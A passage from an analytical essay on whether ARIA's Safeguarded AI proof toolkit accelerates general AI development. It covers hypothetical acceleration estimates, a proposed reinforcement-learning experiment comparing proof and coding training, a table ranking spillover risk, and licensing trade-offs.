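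The usual reply is that the companies would do this training anyway. DeepMind, DeepSeek and ByteDance all built strong provers without ARIA's toolkit. The £59 million budget of ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme is only about 1.5% of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI spent on computing for research and training in 2024. The companies can easily pay for more proof tasks if they need them.

That comparison may understate the offer's importance, because a public resource that cost little to make can be worth a lot to a developer. Volunteers wrote most of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, and DeepMind used the library's proofs to prepare AlphaProof for reinforcement learning.

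ARIA's position also contains a tension, because the toolkit's benefit and harm both depend on what AI companies would have without it. If the toolkit is invaluable to them, it probably speeds them up. If they would soon have something just as good anyway, it speeds them up very little, but ARIA also deserves little credit for making their models better at proof.

ARIA can answer this objection by claiming a different benefit. Companies have strong reasons to train models that write proofs, but much weaker reasons to build a shared language for modelling power grids and hospitals, or software that helps a doctor find gaps in a specification. If ARIA supplies those, society gets verified tools sooner, even though companies would have trained the proof-writing models anyway. This seems to me the better defence of the programme, but it supports building the toolkit more than it supports encouraging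 companies to train on it.

### How to measure the extra acceleration

Nobody has measured how much sooner ARIA makes good proof tools available to AI companies, or how much those tools speed up general AI. Suppose that without ARIA, the companies would have had equally good tools six months later, and that having them now makes general AI progress 2% faster in the meantime. ARIA has then brought general AI forward by about four days (0.02 × 183). If the companies would have needed two years and the tools make progress 10% faster, ARIA has brought it forward by 73 days. Most people would accept four days in exchange for much safer infrastructure, but 73 days is harder to dismiss.

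An experiment could help with the second one. Researchers would give each copy of one general model the same amount of extra reinforcement learning on either formal proofs, maths problems with known answers, or ordinary coding tasks. They would then test every copy on unseen mathematics, coding and long agentic tasks. *MathAdv* (2026) offers a good design for the mathematics tests. It pairs problems in Lean with versions in ordinary language, including some that experts have rewritten to look different while needing the same reasoning. This would help show whether a model had improved at mathematics or only at writing Lean.

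The coding group matters because a company that trains on proofs has to take the computation from other training. Suppose the original model completes 40% of the agentic tasks, the copy trained on proofs completes 44%, and the copy trained on coding completes 46%. Proof training helps, but a company that switched to it from coding would end up with a worse agent than if it had stayed with coding. If the company had run out of useful coding tasks, however, proof training would improve its agent by as much as four percentage points. Dalrymple's remark that companies are eager for new tasks suggests that such a shortage is at least possible.

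Such an experiment would need large models to be convincing, since results from models with seven or eight billion parameters may not hold for larger ones. Learning how much sooner companies got their tools is harder. Download counts wouldn't show it, but companies could disclose whether they trained on ARIA's material and how the model performed without it.

### Which work helps general AI most

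The risk of spillover depends on how much of the work is useful outside its original task. This ranking is an inference from how the training works, since nobody has measured the differences.

| Work | What a general AI developer could use it for | Likely spillover |
|---|---|---|
| General provers and large, varied sets of proof tasks | Training in long, exact reasoning | Highest |
| Fast proof-checking systems for AI agents | Making that training cheaper | High |
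| Verified firewalls and other software | Training in careful coding | Medium |
| Specifications | New tasks, if there are many of them | Low to medium |
| A model of one power grid | Practice at one narrow job | Lowest |

Ammann's 2026 revision of Dalrymple's programme thesis includes plans for the second row. The planned system would run many checks in parallel, close to the language model that writes the proofs, and store counterexamples for the next round of search. These features would help agents verify a firewall, and a company would also want them for reinforcement learning.

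Even specifications can carry risk, because a formal specification without a proof is what a training loop needs as its starting point. Ten specifications for grid controllers would teach a general model very little, but the more than 12,000 in the vericoding benchmark could teach it much more. Grid models could also become useful training data if thousands of companies published theirs in a common format, because together they would form a varied set of planning problems.

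ARIA's licensing rules make spillover harder to limit. ARIA makes the general tools open source or permissively licensed by default, while application teams may keep some of their work private. Openness helps rival countries, which can't trust each other's certificates unless both can inspect the checker. But they need only the small trusted checker for that, and publishing it would add little to what AI companies already get free with Lean. ARIA could publish the checker and reserve its largest collections of training tasks for teams building verified tools, although that would also shut out some independent researchers.
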